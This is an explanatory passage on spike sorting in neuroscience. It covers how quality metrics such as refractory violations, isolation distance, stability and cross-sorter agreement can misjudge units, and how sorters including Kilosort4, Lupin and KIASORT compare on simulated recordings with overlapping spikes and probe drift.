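A laboratory can use SpikeForest to choose a sorter, but not to decide which units in its own recording to trust. Without known spike times, researchers judge units by internal quality metrics. The documentation of SpikeInterface's *Quality Metrics module* separates contamination metrics, which estimate how much noise and how many spikes from other neurons a unit contains, from completeness metrics, which estimate how many of its spikes are missing. These serve as proxies for precision and recall, respectively, but each metric depends on assumptions that may not hold for real neurons.

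### Counting refractory violations

The most widely used metric counts refractory violations, pairs of spikes in one unit that are too close together in time for a single neuron to have fired both. At least one spike in each pair must be foreign. But most foreign spikes don't fall that close to a true one, so the share of violations is usually far below the share of foreign spikes. *Quality Metrics to Accompany Spike Sorting of Extracellular Signals* (Hill, Mehta and Kleinfeld, 2011) gives a formula that relates the two shares.

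Take a unit of $N$ spikes recorded over $T$ seconds, a fraction $F$ of which are foreign, and let $\tau$ be the refractory period. The unit contains $N(1-F)$ true spikes. A foreign spike causes a violation if it falls within $\tau$ before or after a true one, so the true spikes together create $2\tau N(1-F)$ seconds in which a violation can occur. If the foreign spikes come from one other neuron that fires independently, they arrive at a rate of $NF/T$ per second. The expected number of violations is the product:

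$$r = 2\tau N(1-F)\cdot\frac{NF}{T} = \frac{2\tau F(1-F)N^2}{T}.$$

For a unit with 18,000 spikes in an hour and a refractory period of 2 ms, $2\tau N^2/T$ is 360. If 10% of the spikes are foreign, $F(1-F)$ is 0.09, and the unit should contain about 32 violations. If the unit is an even mixture of two neurons, $F(1-F)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25, and the expected count rises to 90. Those violations are 0.5% of the unit's spikes, so a laboratory that accepts every unit with less than 1% violations would treat this mixture as a single neuron.

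Vincent and Economo (2023), in *Assessing cross-contamination in spike-sorted electrophysiology data*, put the usual limits in published work at 0.1 to 1%. Any fixed limit is stricter for fast-firing neurons than for slow ones, because the expected share of violations, $r/N$, is proportional to the firing rate $N/T$. With a 2 ms refractory period, the formula gives these shares:

| Unit's firing rate | 10% foreign spikes | Even mixture of two neurons | Events at random times |
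|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 per second | 0.18% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 10 per second | 0.36% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 per second | 0.72% | 2.0% | 4.0% |

A fast-firing unit with 10% contamination therefore has a larger share of refractory-period violations than an equal mixture that fires five times a second. At that rate, even a unit of pure noise, with events at random times, only just reaches 1%.

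In *Fast, Scalable, Bayesian Spike Identification for Multi-Electrode Arrays*, for example, the sorter built 107 templates, 84% of which had less than 0.5% violations. The paper cites this as evidence that the templates rarely merged neurons, but notes that the percentage is only a lower bound on the number of wrongly assigned spikes. Without each unit's firing rate, a reader can't tell how much contamination 0.5% represents.

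The better practice is to solve the equation for $F$:

$$F = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 - \frac{2rT}{\tau N^2}}\right).$$

The equation also has a larger solution, since 10% and 90% contamination produce the same count. Researchers choose the smaller one because they assume the unit represents the neuron that contributed most of its spikes.

Many sorters ignore any event that falls within a short "censored period" after another, so the closest pairs never appear in the output. Hill and colleagues subtract this period from $\tau$. In their example, a unit fires 10,000 times in 1,000 seconds, with a refractory period of 3 ms and a censored period of 1 ms. Twenty violations then correspond to about 5% contamination.

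The foreign spikes may also come from several neurons, in which case they can violate each other's refractory periods. For $K$ contaminating neurons that contribute equally, Vincent and Economo add a term:

$$r = \frac{2\tau N^2}{T}\left[F(1-F) + \frac{K-1}{2K}F^2\right].$$

In the hour-long example, the number of contaminating neurons hardly matters at 10% contamination, where very many neurons produce 34 violations and a single neuron produces 32. At 50% contamination, the counts are 135 and 90. Vincent and Economo point out that a violation share of 0.5% can mean 5% contamination at 20 spikes per second or 50% at 3 spikes per second, assuming a refractory period of 2.5 ms. The 50% case requires at least two contaminating neurons, because one could produce a violation share of no more than 0.375%.

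Chance also affects the count. A unit with 32 expected violations will typically have between 26 and 38, which gives a contamination estimate of 8 to 12%. If the unit fires once a second, 10% contamination produces 1.3 violations an hour on average, and about a quarter of such units will have none in an hour. In Vincent and Economo's simulations, estimating one unit's contamination to within about a fifth of its value required hundreds of minutes of recording at 1 to 2 spikes per second. Above 5 spikes per second, tens of minutes were enough for units with 5 to 30% contamination.

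They also warn against deleting the spikes that cause violations. In the example with 10% contamination, 1,800 spikes are foreign. Deleting one foreign spike for each of the 32 violations would remove every violation but leave 1,768 foreign spikes, so contamination would still be 9.8%.

### Neurons that fire together or apart

The formula assumes that the two neurons fire independently at steady rates. If their rates vary, with $g(t)$ for the true spikes and $h(t)$ for the foreign ones, the expected count becomes

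$$r = 2\tau\int_0^T g(t)\,h(t)\,dt = 2\tau T\left(\bar g\,\bar h + \mathrm{cov}(g,h)\right),$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar h$ are the average rates and the covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. Hill and colleagues' formula contains only the product of the averages.

The covariance can be as large as the product. In the even mixture above, each neuron fires 2.5 times a second on average and the unit has 90 violations. If both neurons fire only in the first half of the hour, at 5 spikes per second each, the count doubles to 180. If one fires only in the first half and the other only in the second, the count is zero. A unit that gets half its spikes from another neuron can therefore have no violations, or so many that the formula for $F$ has no solution.

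With less contamination, the estimate can look plausible but be badly wrong. If 10% of the unit's spikes come from a second neuron and both neurons fire only in the same half of the hour, the unit has about 65 violations and the formula gives 24% contamination. Neurons that respond to the same stimulus tend to produce such overestimates. Underestimates are more dangerous because the contaminated unit passes as clean. The hippocampal neurons described earlier, which fire in separate places, are an extreme case.

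*Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, a study of real recordings, compared each unit's violations with the number expected if its spikes had fallen at random times. The scores were systematically higher for units that fired rarely overall but responded to calls in bursts, so the researchers chose units by SNR instead. Covariance probably explains part of the difference, since placing spikes at random times spreads them over the whole recording and underestimates how often two cells fire together during a call.

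Vincent and Economo simulated units that had the same firing rate and the same share of violations, but whose true contamination ranged from 13 to 36%, depending on how the neurons' firing rates varied together. The simple formula's error grew in proportion to this covariance. When they accounted for the changing rates and knew every other quantity exactly, the typical error was only 2 percentage points.

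In a real recording, nobody knows when the foreign neuron was active, so Vincent and Economo substitute the activity of other units from the same session, averaged around each stimulus in 50 ms steps. This can correct for cells that respond to the same stimulus, but not for synchrony within a few milliseconds. Their test also favoured the method, because they simulated spikes as independent random events around the changing rates, as their equation assumes. They did not test the method on paired recordings.

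Even in these favourable simulations, ten-minute recordings gave a typical error of 13 percentage points for a single unit. Averages were much more reliable, and the error in the median across 1,000 units was 3 points. Vincent and Economo therefore recommend using violations mainly to judge whole datasets. In 12 public datasets, they found median contamination between 3.1% and 50%, averaging 12.9%. Some laboratories may have removed poor units before publishing their data, so the differences between datasets don't show which sorters or probes are better.

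### Cluster isolation, spike size and missing spikes

Isolation metrics measure how far a unit's spikes lie from other spikes in feature space. Most use the Mahalanobis distance $D$ from the unit's centre. The isolation distance is the Mahalanobis radius at which an ellipsoid centred on the unit contains as many spikes from outside the unit as the unit has of its own. A large value means that few outside spikes are close to the unit.

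The L-ratio gives each outside spike a weight that falls with distance. If the unit's spikes follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom, and the weight of outside spike $i$ is

$$p_i = 1 - F_{\chi^2_d}(D_i^2),$$

where $F_{\chi^2_d}$ is that distribution's cumulative probability. The weight is the chance that a true member of the unit would lie at least as far from the centre. With twelve features, an outside spike with $D^2 = 12$ has a weight of 0.45, and one with $D^2 = 40$ has a weight of 0.00007. The L-ratio combines the weights, so a low value indicates good isolation.

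Researchers had paired recordings for this problem by 2005, when *Quantitative measures of cluster quality for use in extracellular recordings* used simultaneous intracellular and extracellular data from the hippocampus, supplied by György Buzsáki. But the measures depend on each neuron's cluster of spikes having the assumed shape. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* warns that metrics built on normal distributions may be of limited use when the data don't follow them. The stretched cluster of a bursting neuron is one example.

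Isolation metrics can also mislead even when the clouds have the right shape. If the sorter merges two neurons with nearly the same template, their spikes form one compact cloud that may be far from everything else, so the merged unit scores well. If the sorter instead splits one neuron into two units, the two halves of its cloud lie right against each other, so both units score badly even though neither contains spikes from another neuron.

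Hill and colleagues estimate error rates directly from the overlap between clouds of spikes. They fit a normal distribution to each of two neighbouring units, calculate the probability that each spike in one unit came from the other, and average these probabilities. For one unit in their example, this gave a contamination estimate of 2.6%, compared with 12% from refractory violations. Foreign spikes may come from outside the neighbouring clouds that the sorter has found, so refractory violations should generally give the higher estimate. As a precaution, they report the larger of the two.

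Researchers also use SNR, because large spikes are usually easier to detect and separate, but it doesn't measure errors directly. A merge of two neurons with large spikes has a high SNR, and so does either half of a split.

These metrics all give little information about missing spikes. Hill and colleagues estimate how many fell below the detection threshold by fitting a normal curve to the sizes of the detected spikes and calculating the area in the missing tail. If a neuron's spikes average 70 µV with a standard deviation of 20 µV, a threshold of 50 µV would miss about 16% of them. The estimate will be inaccurate for a neuron whose spikes shrink during a burst, because their sizes don't follow a single normal curve. It also can't account for spikes that the sorter detected but assigned to another unit.

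### Three metrics and five sorters

Magland and colleagues tested how well such metrics predict a unit's true accuracy. They sorted simulated tetrode recordings from SpikeForest with five programs and kept the units with an SNR of at least 5. For each unit, they compared accuracy with SNR, firing rate and a violation ratio. This ratio is the number of spike pairs less than 2.5 ms apart divided by the number expected if the unit's spikes occurred at random times, which removes the direct effect of firing rate on the share of violations.

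| Sorter | Metrics that predicted accuracy | Metrics that did not, or did so much less well |
|---|---|---|
| IronClust | SNR, violation ratio | Firing rate |
| Kilosort | SNR, firing rate | Violation ratio |
| SpyKING CIRCUS | SNR, firing rate | Violation ratio |
| Kilosort2 | Firing rate | SNR, violation ratio |
| MountainSort4 | Firing rate | SNR, violation ratio |

No metric worked for all five sorters, even on the same recordings. A laboratory that learned to trust the violation ratio with IronClust could therefore be misled after switching to Kilosort2.

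Magland and colleagues don't explain the differences, but the sorters' methods suggest some reasons. A metric can predict a sorter's accuracy only if it responds to the errors that sorter makes. If a sorter mostly misses spikes or splits neurons, its inaccurate units will have few violations. SpyKING CIRCUS also uses relative timing to merge units, so timing is not an independent check on its output.

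Splits might also explain why firing rate was useful for four of the sorters. A unit that contains only a fifth of a neuron's spikes has a low firing rate and low accuracy. But discarding units with low firing rates would also remove neurons that rarely fire.

A linear combination of the three metrics predicted accuracy better than any one of them. Part of this advantage is automatic if the same units were used to fit and evaluate the combination, since a least-squares fit with three predictors can't be worse than a fit with one of them. The test also covered only one of SpikeForest's simulated studies. Its simulator placed spikes at random times, so the violation ratio wasn't tested on neurons that fire together. Magland and colleagues wrote that they were ready to extend the comparison to the whole database and to more metrics.

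SNR was also a poor way to identify the 147 spurious units that Kilosort2 returned on a simulated recording by Buccino and colleagues, because many of them had a high SNR. Kilosort2's own filter, which removes units with more than 20% estimated contamination, missed most of them too.

Buccino and colleagues' definition of a spurious unit suggests how one could pass both tests. They count a unit as spurious if its best agreement score with any known neuron is below 0.2. A unit that contains 15% of a neuron's spikes and nothing else meets this definition, although every spike in it is real. Its template is the same as the neuron's, so its SNR is just as high, and it has no refractory violations. Buccino and colleagues don't report how many of the 147 units were such fragments.

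### Sorting the same data again

A different approach is to disturb the data slightly, run the sorter again and see whether it finds the same units. Barnett, Magland and Greengard (2015), in *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information*, developed several such tests. They don't require access to the sorter's features or assume a particular kind of noise, so they can be applied to almost any automatic sorter. If two runs place $n$ and $n'$ spikes in matching units and $q$ of those spikes are the same, the unit's stability is

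$$f = \frac{2q}{n + n'}.$$

Barnett and colleagues treat stability as an upper limit on accuracy. If changes no larger than the noise move many spikes to other units, the original assignment was probably unreliable, but a stable assignment can still be wrong.

The first test ran a simple sorter repeatedly on 6,901 snippets from a rat's motor cortex. The sorter used k-means, a clustering method that starts from random centres and moves them until they settle. Some units were unstable when the sorter kept the best of ten attempts per run, but every unit was almost perfectly stable when it kept the best of 100, because it found practically the same solution each time. Rerunning the sorter was then no longer informative, and it never would be for a sorter without randomness.

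They therefore varied the data as well, by dividing the snippets into three random groups, sorting two of the groups separately, and using each resulting set of templates to label the third. In this test, four of the eight units had stabilities of only 70 to 90%.

To see how this test handled a known error, the team took 1,584 snippets that formed three clearly separate clouds and set the sorter to find four. It split the largest cloud in half. The two halves had a stability of about 87%, which rose to about 98.5% with 100 times as many snippets, although the split was just as wrong. With more data, the sorter placed the false boundary in nearly the same position each time, so long recordings made the error look more trustworthy.

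A method that the team calls self-blurring does better on this problem. It adds noise to each snippet that it takes from other snippets in the same unit:

$$\tilde x_j = x_j + \gamma\left(x_{\pi(j)} - w_k\right).$$

Here $x_j$ is a snippet in unit $k$, $x_{\pi(j)}$ is a randomly chosen snippet from the same unit, $w_k$ is the unit's template and $\gamma$ sets the amount of noise. Few spikes will cross the boundary between two units if it runs through an empty region, but many will if it cuts through the middle of a dense cloud. The wrongly split halves now had a stability of about 75%, and this didn't rise with 100 times as much data.

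Self-blurring can also make good units look unstable, because it enlarges every cloud and may push neighbouring clouds into each other. Barnett and colleagues' alternative, noise reversal, replaces each snippet $x_j$ with $2w_k - x_j$, which flips the noise without enlarging it. But the split halves scored 89% under noise reversal, so a stability score that sounds high can still indicate a serious error.

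None of the tests reliably reveals a merge. When the team set the sorter to find only four units in the original motor cortex data, all four were very stable under both self-blurring and noise reversal. But the sorter had found additional distinct waveforms in runs with more units, so some of the four must have combined several neurons.

Barnett and colleagues also tried noise reversal on a full recording from a monkey retina, with a sorter that returned ten units. The five with the largest waveforms were stable, and the same five had clear refractory periods. The agreement is encouraging, but both metrics are internal, and both can miss a merge of two neurons that rarely fire together.

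### Agreement between sorters

Sorters that work differently might make different mistakes, and if so, a unit that several of them find is more likely to be real. Buccino and colleagues tested this with six sorters on their simulated recording. The sorters returned 1,921 units in all, and all six agreed on only 139, even though a half match again counted as agreement.

Almost no spurious unit was found by more than one sorter. Only four of Kilosort2's 147 spurious units matched a unit from another sorter, and the other five sorters each had between one and four spurious units that did. Comparing two sorters was enough to identify nearly all the spurious units, but any comparison of fewer than four also wrongly rejected a significant share of the real neurons that only one sorter had found. With the best pair, Kilosort2 and IronClust, Buccino and colleagues identified 96% of the spurious units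 and 95% of the real ones.

Neurons that several sorters found tended to have a higher SNR. A laboratory that keeps only these shared units will therefore lose some low-SNR neurons, including those that only its best sorter can find. On this recording, Kilosort2 was almost perfectly accurate even on low-SNR neurons, whereas the accuracy of the other five sorters depended on SNR.

The few shared spurious units show that sorters can agree on an error, and the test probably understates how often they do. If two sorters both merge the same two equally active neurons, their merged units agree perfectly. Each merged unit also scores 0.5 against either neuron, and Buccino and colleagues counted units as spurious only if they scored below 0.2, so their count leaves these merges out. Merges were rare in this simulation, with two in Kilosort2's output, but the neurons fired independently and the background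 was Gaussian noise.

Real recordings give sorters more opportunities to make the same mistake. Any sorter that starts by looking for clouds of spikes has trouble with a neuron that fires too rarely to form one, such as a normally silent hippocampal cell that fires during ripples. Several sorters could easily assign that neuron's spikes to the same active neighbour. Lussac (Llobet, Wyngaard and Barbour, 2022) automatically merges several sortings of a recording, but merging can't remove an error that all of them contain.

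Buccino and colleagues also compared agreement between sorters with the selections of the two experts who had checked Kilosort2's units from a mouse recording. Of the units that at least one other sorter had also found, 85% matched the first expert's selection and 90% matched the second's, compared with 19% and 24% of the units that only Kilosort2 had found. Agreement between sorters can therefore reasonably replace manual correction. But the experts agreed on only 226 of 351 units (64%), so their selections are a weak substitute for ground truth.

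### Programs that learn to correct a sorting

Developers have begun to combine several metrics in programs that correct a sorter's output automatically. *Automatized curation of spike sorting clusters* (Jain, 2024) describes an attempt to use machine learning to reduce the manual work of finding false units. *SLAy-ing oversplitting errors in high-density electrophysiology spike sorting* presents SLAy, a program that looks for units to merge by comparing their waveforms with a neural network and measuring how far the relative timing of their spikes departs from chance.

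SLAy's developers tested it on recordings with simulated splits, where they knew which units belonged together. It found most of the correct merges and made almost no wrong ones. They also compared it with human curators on data from various species, brain regions and probes, and it agreed with them about 85% of the time. The results on simulated splits are evidence of accuracy if real sorters split neurons in similar ways. The comparison with curators shows only that SLAy makes similar decisions, some of which may be wrong.

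The same distinction applies to programs such as UnitRefine and Bombcell, which combine metrics to classify units. A classifier that learns from human labels may learn the curators' preferences. For example, a program trained on labels from the more generous operators in the tetrode experiments could match those labels closely and still misclassify many units, and only a test against neurons with known spike times could show how many.

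### Which errors each metric can detect

Some entries in this table come from the tests described above, and others follow from the way the metric works.

| Error | Metrics that can detect it | Metrics that can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge of two neurons that fire independently | Refractory violations, given enough spikes | SNR; isolation, if the spikes form one cloud; stability; agreement, if other sorters make the same merge |
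| Merge of two neurons that rarely fire together | Agreement, if another sorter separates them; isolation only if the sorter has put one neuron's other spikes in a nearby unit | Refractory violations; SNR; stability |
| Split into large parts | Isolation, which is low for both parts; self-blurring and noise reversal; similar waveforms combined with relative timing | Refractory violations; SNR; stability under subsampling in long recordings |
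| Small fragment of a neuron's spikes returned as a unit | Agreement; firing rate, though it also flags neurons that really are slow | Refractory violations; SNR |
| Unit made up of random noise | Refractory violations, if adjusted for firing rate; agreement | A fixed limit on the share of violations, if the unit fires slowly |
| Spikes too small to cross the detection threshold | Estimate from the distribution of spike sizes | Refractory violations; isolation; agreement, if the sorters use similar thresholds |
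| Neuron missed entirely | Comparison with a sorter that found it | Every metric calculated only from the units that the sorter returned |

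## Overlapping spikes and probe movement in simulated recordings

If a sorter misses a neuron entirely, internal metrics have no unit to assess. To count missed neurons, researchers need a recording in which they know every neuron, which only a full simulation provides. Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012), in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*, simulated single-channel recordings with up to 20 neurons. The number that sorting identified correctly levelled off at about 8 to 10. In simulations with many neurons, sorting was also twice as likely to miss those that fired rarely.

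Counting merges and spurious units also requires complete ground truth, which paired and hybrid recordings lack. Measuring how many spikes a sorter loses when two neurons fire together requires the spike times of both. A simulation provides every neuron's spike times, but it can only reveal errors that its artificial spikes and noise cause. SpikeForest's simulations didn't reproduce the errors seen in real recordings, since they often reversed which of precision and recall was higher.

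### Spikes that coincide

Overlaps are common even when neurons fire independently. If 20 neurons near a probe each fire five times a second at random, about 17% of any one neuron's spikes fall within 1 ms of a spike from another. Some of those neurons will be too far apart for their waveforms to mix, however.

Experimenters have tested overlaps on real cells by recording two neurons at once, as Wehr and colleagues did in the locust. In 2015, another group recorded from inside two neurons beside a tetrode and reported that a filter-based template-matching method could sort spikes accurately even when they overlapped. But each such experiment tests only one pair of waveforms, and the difficulty of sorting overlapping spikes depends on how similar the two waveforms are.

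In 2022, developers of SpikeInterface tested many pairs in simulated recordings, each with 20 neurons around a 32-electrode probe. They measured the likeness of two templates by their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{\langle w_a, w_b\rangle}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_b\rVert},$$

which is 1 for templates of the same shape and 0 for templates that don't overlap at all. For every pair of neurons they took the spikes that fell within 2 ms of each other and calculated the share that each sorter recovered.

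Most of the sorters had an overall accuracy of about 0.95 but missed many of the coincident spikes. They missed more when the delay between the two spikes was shorter and when the templates were more alike. Kilosort, Kilosort2 and SpyKING CIRCUS, which use template matching to subtract fitted templates from the voltage trace, did best. HerdingSpikes and IronClust, which rely on clustering and have no method for separating overlaps, did much worse. Kilosort3 and YASS also use template matching, but they missed coincident spikes even when the templates were quite different.

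All the sorters also did badly when the similarity was negative, which happens if one neuron's spike points upwards on electrodes where the other's points downwards. The two waveforms then partly cancel, and the combined spike may be too small to detect.

### When lost coincidences matter

Losing coincident spikes hardly affects a neuron's measured firing rate, but it can reverse a conclusion about synchrony. Suppose two neurons each fire 10,000 times in 1,000 seconds and produce 300 pairs of spikes within 1 ms of each other. Independent neurons firing at the same rates would produce about 200 such pairs, so these two tend to fire together. If the sorter loses one spike from half of the 300 pairs, taking equally from both neurons, each neuron loses only 75 spikes, but 150 pairs remain and the neurons appear to avoid firing together.

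| | True value | After sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes per neuron | 10,000 | 9,925 |
| Coincidences expected by chance | 200 | 197 |
| Observed coincidences | 300 | 150 |
| Observed divided by expected | 1.50 | 0.76 |

Each neuron has a recall above 0.99, and its estimated firing rate is wrong by less than 1%. But the two neurons now seem to avoid firing together, when they actually fire together 50% more often than chance. If the sorter loses a spike from a fraction $q$ of coincident pairs, the ratio in the last row is multiplied by about $1-q$. At $q = 0.5, $ two neurons that fire together twice as often as chance would look independent.

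In the 2022 simulations, some of the sorters that handled overlaps poorly gave coincidence counts at short delays that were wrong by more than 50%. A laboratory could still use these sorters to measure how often a neuron responds to a stimulus, but not to study synchrony. An average accuracy of 0.95 doesn't show which of these uses a sorter is suited to.

Most sorters recovered nearly the same share of coincident spikes when the firing rate rose from 5 to 15 spikes per second or the neurons fired together more often. The total loss still grows, because a larger proportion of spikes coincide. This could matter a great deal in the hippocampus, where ripples make many neurons fire almost at once.

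### How movement splits and merges units

Drift changes a neuron's template even if the neuron itself does not change. Take two electrodes, A and B, with B 20 µm above A, and two identical neurons, each 20 µm to the side of the probe. Neuron 1 starts level with A and neuron 2 level with B. If a spike measures 100 µV at a distance of 20 µm and falls with the square of the distance, the electrodes record these sizes as the tissue moves up:

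| Upward movement | Neuron 1 on A / B | Neuron 2 on A / B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µm | 100 / 50 µV | 50 / 100 µV |
| 10 µm | 80 / 80 µV | 31 / 80 µV |
| 20 µm | 50 / 100 µV | 20 / 50 µV |

After 20 µm of movement, neuron 1 looks exactly as neuron 2 did at the start. A sorter that ignores the movement may split neuron 1 into an early and a late unit. It may also merge neuron 1's late spikes with neuron 2's early ones.

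Many sorters therefore estimate the movement and then try to undo it. A common method, kriging, replaces the voltage at each electrode with a weighted average of the voltages nearby,

$$\hat s(p, t) = \sum_i k_i(p)\, s_i(t),$$

where $p$ is the point in the tissue that the electrode should still be facing, $s_i$ is the voltage on electrode $i$, and the weights $k_i$ depend on how far that electrode is from $p$.

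This correction loses information. After a movement of 10 µm, neuron 1 is level with the midpoint between A and B, where an electrode would have recorded 100 µV. A plain average of the signals from A and B gives 80 µV. The missing 20 µV is twice the typical noise, so a template made before the movement no longer fits. Averaging also reduces independent noise from 10 to 7 µV, so the noise level changes with the movement. Better-chosen weights reduce these errors but can't recover detail that no electrode recorded.

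### Kilosort4 on drifting simulations

For *Spike sorting with Kilosort4*, Pachitariu, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) wanted to simulate neurons whose waveforms changed with movement as real ones do. They searched more than 500 public Neuropixels recordings and found 11 with continuous drift of at least 40 µm, the distance after which the probe's pattern of electrodes repeats. This drift moved neurons past the electrodes, so the team could measure each neuron's waveform at many positions.

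Each simulation contained 600 known neurons and 600 unscored sources of fainter background activity. The team tested several patterns of probe movement, including slow, fast and sudden shifts. A neuron's score was one minus the sum of its false positive and missed spike rates, which is usually slightly stricter than accuracy. The team counted a neuron as found if it scored above 0.8.

Kilosort4 found 80 to 90% of the neurons. IronClust, the best sorter outside the Kilosort family, generally found about 50%. SpyKING CIRCUS and MountainSort4 did as well as IronClust when drift was low but much worse when it was high. Kilosort4 also came first in tests without drift, both on hybrid recordings with 300 known neurons and on a full simulation with 600.

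These are large differences, but the team that developed Kilosort4 also designed the simulations. It tested the versions of other developers' sorters available in December 2022, adjusting some settings to improve their results. The simulated neurons came from real recordings, which makes them more convincing than invented waveforms. But the known neurons were modelled on well-isolated units, so the success rate of 80 to 90% applies to neurons like those that had already been sorted successfully.

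Most sorters, including Kilosort4, returned between 50 and 100 false positive units with few refractory violations. Pachitariu and colleagues think these are mostly fragments of real neurons. In an earlier simulation by Buccino and colleagues, Kilosort2 returned 147 spurious units. Pachitariu and colleagues object to that simulation because its waveforms came from detailed models of individual cells. They found that such waveforms fell outside the range of those recorded from real neurons, and they attribute the large number of false positives in the earlier simulation to this mismatch.

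That objection weakens the case against Kilosort2 but doesn't remove it, because two experts also rejected many of its units from a real mouse recording. The false positive counts also aren't comparable, because they depend on the score a unit needs to match a neuron. A unit with half of one neuron's spikes counts as a false positive if the minimum score is 0.8, but not if it is 0.2, the limit Buccino and colleagues used.

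Pachitariu and colleagues then switched off one step of Kilosort4 at a time. Results became much worse without drift correction, template matching or the use of relative timing to decide on splits and merges. Although the simulated movement varied along the probe, correcting the whole probe by the same amount worked almost as well as correcting each part separately. They suggest that some steps can repair errors left by others. If so, a spike sorter may score well overall even when one of its steps works poorly.

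### Scoring one step at a time

In *Opening the black box*, Garcia, Halcrow and colleagues (2026) scored each sorting step separately by giving it the correct output of the step before. They tested clustering on the exact spike times, which excluded detection errors, and template matching with the true templates, which excluded errors from both detection and clustering. This method cannot test detection or clustering in paired or hybrid recordings, because too few of the spikes are known.

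Their simulator generated ten-minute recordings from 500 neurons along a 384-channel Neuropixels-like probe, with Gaussian noise. Each neuron's waveform was a sum of decaying exponentials with random settings, and the waveform shrank with distance from the cell. The team made two versions of each recording with the same spikes, one static and one with drift. They estimated the drift with DREDGE, an established method, and then corrected it by kriging.

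For detection, they compared an ordinary threshold with matched filtering, which looks for places where the trace resembles typical spike shapes. *A Model-Based Spike Sorting Algorithm for Removing Correlation Artifacts in Multi-Neuron Recordings* describes matched filtering as optimal for isolated waveforms of known shape and size in white noise. Real spikes often overlap, so it may not be optimal in practice. In the simulation, it found somewhat more of the small spikes than the threshold, but it took longer and seemed to miss more of the very large ones, perhaps because collisions had distorted them. Even with matched filtering, recall began to drop when the SNR was below 20, which corresponds to a 200 µV spike in 10 µV of noise. Template matching can later recover many of the missed spikes.

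Clustering caused more serious errors. Even with the exact spike times and no movement, the best method found only about 420 of the 500 neurons. Having an SNR too low to separate different neurons' spikes was a bigger problem than a low firing rate. When the probe moved, every method did much worse, even after motion correction. Kilosort's clustering, which works on small stretches of the probe, declined especially sharply. Methods that clustered all the spikes together or discarded very small clusters declined somewhat less.

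Template matching worked well on static recordings when given the true templates, at least for neurons with a high signal-to-noise ratio. The four algorithms tested had similar accuracy, although the one that looked for matches only at detected peaks did worse on small spikes. Wobble, which aligns templates at a finer time resolution than the recording's sampling rate, was the best at separating coincident spikes. Motion correction greatly reduced the accuracy of all four.

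Earlier work had found a similar loss even when sorters received the true movement, so errors in estimating the movement were not the main cause. Garcia and colleagues blamed the interpolation and tested an alternative that moves the templates instead of the voltage trace. They stored 201 copies of each template, one for every micrometre from 100 µm below its original position to 100 µm above, and used the copy that fitted the estimated movement. Accuracy was almost the same, although the method had seemed promising because templates contain less noise than traces.

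Garcia and colleagues then gave the algorithm each neuron's true template at every position, which is possible only in a simulation. Accuracy improved but remained lower than in the static recording. This test involved no interpolation, so interpolation caused only part of the original loss. The rest may arise because a neuron's spikes become smaller on every electrode when it moves into a gap between them. They ran this test only with the algorithm that looks at detected peaks, so the remaining loss may be smaller with the others.

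### Lupin and its reviewers

The team used these results to build a new sorter, Lupin, which combines matched filtering and Wobble with one of the better clustering methods. On the simulated recordings, it was more accurate than Kilosort4 with and without movement and returned fewer false positives. It was also faster and doesn't need a graphics processor. All the sorters occasionally missed neurons with large spikes, even in static recordings, probably because a neighbour had a very similar template. All of them became much less accurate when the probe moved.

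Garcia and colleagues also tried to rebuild Kilosort4 from their own components. The copy did worse than the original and returned more units that matched no neuron well. They attribute this partly to the lack of a step in which Kilosort4 clusters the spikes again after template matching. But when Pachitariu and colleagues switched off this step in the original, Kilosort4 missed more neurons while producing almost the same number of false positives. The missing step therefore probably doesn't explain all of the copy's extra units, and a component's score may depend on details of how it was rebuilt.

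The journal eLife published the preprint *Opening the black box* with its reviews in April 2026. The editors called the study valuable but its evidence incomplete, because it relied on one simulation, had too little variety in its test data and left out details of the algorithms. One reviewer warned that choosing the best component for each step makes it easy to fit a sorter to a particular benchmark. A second noted that the slowest neurons would fire only about 60 times in ten minutes, and that results from one type of probe may not apply to others. This reviewer also asked for statistical tests and called the simulator an ad hoc procedure. A third thought that artificial data needn't match experiments perfectly to be useful, provided users check how well it resembles their own recordings.

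The most important warning is that Lupin may be fitted to the benchmark. The team chose its components because they did best on recordings from the team's own simulator, then compared Lupin with Kilosort4 on more recordings from that simulator. These contained new random neurons, so Lupin could not succeed by memorising particular cells, but the kinds of waveform and the Gaussian noise were the same. Kilosort4's developers had worked mainly with real Neuropixels data. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Lupin suits this simulator better, but much weaker evidence that it would be the better choice for a laboratory.

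This objection applies less to the results for individual steps, because every clustering and matching method lost accuracy after motion correction, including those the team had not developed. The size of the loss could still depend on the simulator, since its formula for how spikes shrink with distance determines how much detail interpolation destroys.

*KIASORT* introduces another sorter, which tracks each neuron's movement separately. Its developers compared it with Kilosort4 on their own simulations. The table shows how the results varied with the simulated movement.

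| New sorter | Simulated movement | Result reported by its developers |
|---|---|---|
| Kilosort4 | None, or several patterns that varied along the probe | Best in every condition |
| Lupin | None, or the same for every neuron | More accurate than Kilosort4 in both conditions |
| KIASORT | None, uniform, or different for each neuron | Similar to Kilosort4 with no or uniform movement, better when movement differed between neurons |

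All three teams reported success on simulations they had designed. They may all have made real improvements, because their tests pose different problems. KIASORT's advantage, for example, matters only if neighbouring neurons in real tissue move by different amounts. An independent team would need to run all three algorithms on the same data to tell whether the reported success came from better methods or favourable tests.

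### A simulated cortex

In *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, Laquitaine and colleagues placed virtual probes in a large model of connected cortical neurons, with different cell types and layers. Their public dataset (2025) includes spontaneous activity and responses to stimuli, recorded with a virtual Neuropixels probe and a denser one.

The sorters isolated only about 10% of the neurons within 50 µm of the probe. Pachitariu and colleagues report 80 to 90% for Kilosort4, but that is a percentage of the 600 known neurons in their test, which were modelled on well-isolated units. Laquitaine and colleagues' 10% is a percentage of all the neurons close to the probe, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. The 10% is the more relevant figure for a laboratory that wants to know how complete its recording is. Harris and colleagues' estimate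 for tetrodes in the hippocampus was similarly low.

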